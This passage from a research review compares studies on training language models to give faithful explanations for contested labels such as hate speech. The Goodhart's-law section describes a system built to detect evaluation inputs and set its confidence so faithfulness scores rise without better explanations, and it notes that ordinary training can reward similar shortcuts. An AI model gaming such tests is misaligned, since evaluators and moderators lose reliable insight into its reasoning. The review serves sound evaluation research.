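| Llama | HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama | Latent Hate | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama | Implicit Hate | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

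After a further round of preference training, T5 scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.61 on the three datasets, better than it did on any of them without the exchange. Llama's scores always remained below its own results in the last column.

On HateXplain, T5 became more accurate after learning from Llama's reasons, which crowd workers preferred, while Llama became less accurate after learning from T5's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more plausible explanations reduced accuracy. But crowd workers' preferences can't fully explain the results, because T5's reasons helped Llama on Latent Hate, and the crowd workers judged only HateXplain. Llama's reasons may also have been more useful for training simply because Llama was the stronger model.

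The exchange usually moved each model's writing style towards the other's, according to a separate classifier. It also made the models' reasons slightly less consistent with their labels. For Llama on HateXplain, the share of reasons that contradicted the label rose from 1.2% to 3.6%. GPT-4o-mini judged consistency from the label and the reason alone, so its judgements don't show whether the reasons were faithful.

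### Does training on labels spoil explanations?

Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, trained Llama 3 8B to give the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, with no explanations in the training data. Before and after training, the model wrote an explanation and then an answer, 16 times per question. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, rated each explanation for coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy. The researchers compared every explanation from the trained model with every one from the original:

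win minus loss = share of comparisons the trained model won − share it lost

A model compared with itself would score 0.

| Questions | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: labels and remedy | Win minus loss: labels | Win minus loss: labels and remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA-Rat (algebra) | 47.1% | 47.7% | 51.1% | −15.6 | −4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 76.4% | 81.0% | 82.0% | −26.4 | +3.3 |
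| LogiQA (logic) | 41.4% | 45.2% | 46.6% | −30.9 | +6.9 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 71.7% | 87.4% | 87.0% | −23.3 | −7.0 |

Label training raised accuracy on all four sets, though barely on algebra, and lowered the rated quality of the explanations by 15.6 to 30.9 percentage points. Between 40% and 62% of the comparisons were ties. Villa-Arenas and colleagues suggest that training a model to choose from fixed answers does not reward it for setting out its reasoning.

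Their remedy is a round of preference training after the label training. The model answers each training question four times with explanations, and the preferred explanation depends on how it did:

- **Always right:** the highest-rated explanation wins over a lower-rated one.
- **Sometimes right:** the highest-rated explanation that led to the right answer wins over a lower-rated one that led to a wrong answer.
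- **Always wrong:** the original model receives the correct answer and writes an argument for it, which wins over the explanations of the wrong answers.

This recovered most of the lost quality, and on two sets the explanations were better than the original model's. Choosing the preferred explanations by ratings alone did less well, scoring −5.9 on logic compared with +6.9.

All these figures are a language model's ratings, so they measure something closer to plausibility than faithfulness. Training also used the same five criteria as the final evaluation, with a smaller Llama model as the judge, so the model may partly have learned what Llama models rate highly. The rule for questions the model always gets wrong would be a problem on contested text. A model that always agreed with annotator C would count as always wrong about the invented post, and the rule would train it to write the majority's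 argument instead. It might then explain the majority's label well, regardless of what had produced that label.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka came closer to testing faithfulness in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025). They tested two sizes of Tulu 2, a model family built on Llama 2, on sentiment in tweets, natural language inference and news topics. The models explained their labels by naming the most important word (attribution), rewriting the text with that word blanked out (redaction), or changing one word to reverse the label (counterfactual). The score is the share of explanations for which making the edit changed the model's label.

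Training on correct labels raised accuracy from between 71% and 82% to about 90% on every task, but the average explanation score fell from 0.18 to 0.14. The score fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, including all six on news topics, where it roughly halved.

This fall appears to support the claim, but part of it may reflect steadier labels rather than worse explanations, because the score also depends on how easily a model's label changes. Training on labels usually makes a model more confident, and a confident model may keep its label whichever single word is removed. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to measure how often removing the best possible word changed each trained model's label.

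Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, assume that training language models only on labels makes them stop explaining, which they call "explanation collapse". They cite earlier work for this and do not measure it in their main experiments. To address it, they have a larger model write reasons for the known labels, using dataset statistics and similar past cases, and then train a small model on those reasons. They use tabular data, such as loan applications, so their results provide little evidence about disputed posts.

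### Do faithful explanations carry over to new texts?

Doi and colleagues also trained models to explain themselves more faithfully. No one can write the true explanations in advance, because they depend on the model, so the researchers built approximate ones from each model's own behaviour:

1. The model labels a text.
2. The researchers blank out each word in turn and measure how far the probability of that label falls.
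3. They take the word with the largest fall.
4. They turn it into an explanation in one of the three styles.

With the keyword classifier and the invented post, the attribution would be the word "refugee", the redaction would be "This was a lovely street before the [blank] families moved in", and the counterfactual might replace "refugee" with "new". All three would reveal the fault that the sentence about blame conceals. For the blame classifier, one word is a poor summary, since the blame comes from how the words combine.

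The researchers trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to preserve its other skills. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations. The table shows the larger, 13-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment | Inference | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
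| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

In many texts, no single word can change the label, so a score of 0.255 doesn't mean that three quarters of the explanations were false. On a sample of sentiment tweets, the constructed attributions themselves changed this model's label only 30% of the time before training, and with two labels, no other single word could have done better.

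The paper reports no significant drop in accuracy, but its detailed results show some large ones. The larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after training on attributions, and its accuracy on the inference task fell by 11 to 16 points whichever style of explanation the researchers used. These drops are some evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness scores. They also cast doubt on part of the gain in faithfulness scores, because a model that has become less sure of its labels may change them more readily. This can't explain the whole gain, since the same model's accuracy and faithfulness scores both rose on sentiment.

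How well the training carried over to new tasks depended on the explanation style. After learning attributions on sentiment, the larger model scored 0.072 higher on inference and 0.044 higher on news topics. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals struggled to explain their labels faithfully on new tasks. The paper doesn't identify a cause. Perhaps attributions transfer because the answer has the same simple form in every task, whereas a counterfactual needs a word that suits the new labels. Replacing "hate" with "love" reverses a tweet's sentiment but won't turn a sports story into a business story. The poor transfer of redactions is harder to explain, because they depend on the same word as attributions. A model that learns to copy out a whole tweet with one word blanked out may also learn patterns that suit only tweets.

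Learning one style of explanation often improved the others within the same task. For example, models trained on attributions for sentiment also wrote better redactions and counterfactuals. On sentiment the models tended to name words like "hate" and "not", and on news they named words like "Iraq" and "Google", so they weren't simply repeating a fixed list.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the insertion test into a training objective. After each insertion, the model explained its new answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded the explanation as follows:

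reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the word and the answer changed, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

They balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer, so mentioning every inserted word, or none, earns the reward only half the time. They measured the results with a simpler form of the correlational test, which records whether a word changed the answer but not by how much. For example, if 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those words and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6.

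The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on natural language inference and questions about social situations. With inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. These correlations correspond to handling about 77% and 70% of the words correctly, if the explanations omit important words about as often as they mention unimportant ones.

The paper also tests hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". It reports correlations for these hints of 0.664 and 0.607 on familiar data and up to 0.691 on unseen datasets. It reports the same three figures for another training method, so at least one set may be a mistake.

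The other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this moderately well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but their explanations still tended to omit the important words. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to mention it.

Transfer to a different kind of insertion was much weaker. After training only on inserted words, Llama had a correlation of 0.178 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from hints to inserted words.

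Neither study held out topics. Doi and colleagues changed the whole task, and Cheah and colleagues changed the dataset or the kind of insertion, so the claim that explanations fail on new topics remains untested. Measuring accuracy on new topics wouldn't test it either, because training on explanations can improve labels on unseen tasks, and even random words can produce part of such a benefit.

### Why training on a faithfulness score may teach only the score

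Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies it to explanations. A score may track explanation quality well in existing systems, but that link can weaken once developers build systems to raise the score.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far a score can rise without any improvement in the explanations. They put a second model in front of a BERT classifier of film reviews to recognise whether the input was a full review, only the highlighted words, or the review without them. Full reviews still went to the original classifier. The system set its confidence in the label to 1 when the input was only the highlighted words, and to 0 when it was the review without them.

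The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, and the highlights on full reviews were essentially unchanged. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention highlights. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. On the invented post, the trick would raise the comprehensiveness of "refugee families" from 0.55 to the maximum of 0.90 by setting the probability to zero when those words are missing.

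No honest developer would build this system, but ordinary training could lead to a milder version of it. A model can raise its comprehensiveness score either by highlighting the words it relies on or by becoming less confident whenever a text has gaps, so training on that score rewards both.

Cheah and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts and found that their models did not copy more of the question into their explanations. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Qwen's reasoning also got shorter when Dong and colleagues rewarded only correct labels. A short explanation is less likely to mention an unimportant word by accident, but it also gives a moderator less information.

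Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update those records. Training may have changed the model's answers too, so some of the gain may have come from answers shifting to match the old records. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they did not measure accuracy after training or how plausible the explanations were.

Even with up-to-date records, the reward would miss the same false explanations that the insertion test misses. The keyword classifier's false explanation about blame would receive the full reward every time because it doesn't mention the added word.

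A good safeguard is to judge a trained model with a different test from the one used in training. Evaluators could test a model trained on inserted words by editing words already in the text, or by checking whether its explanations help someone predict its labels on related posts. Llama scored 0.178 on hints and 0.536 on inserted words, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the training test.

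### Measuring faithfulness, plausibility and new topics together

None of these studies measures all three of faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy on held-out topics for a contested label, although another study may. The table shows how close some of them come.

| Study | Label | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Accuracy on new material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resck and colleagues | Hate speech | Deletion scores, familiar posts only | Match with human highlights, familiar posts only | On another dataset |
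| Upadhyaya and colleagues | Stance | Students' ratings only | Students' ratings | On held-out topics |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | Sentiment | Deletion scores on familiar and new kinds of review | Not measured | On new kinds of review |
| Doi and colleagues | Sentiment, inference, news topics | Edits that should change the label, including on new tasks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cheah and colleagues | Inference and question answering | Insertion tests, including on new datasets | Not measured | Not measured |

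*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) also has a model label and explain examples from unseen datasets, but its task is natural language inference.

Resck and colleagues come closest, and their setup would need only a few changes. A researcher could leave every post about one target group out of training, then measure accuracy, deletion scores and agreement with human highlights on those posts. The deletion scores would need a random baseline, since they can rise simply because the texts are unfamiliar. Each annotator's highlights should be kept separate, because a merged set could make a model's explanation seem implausible when it matches one annotator's reasons.
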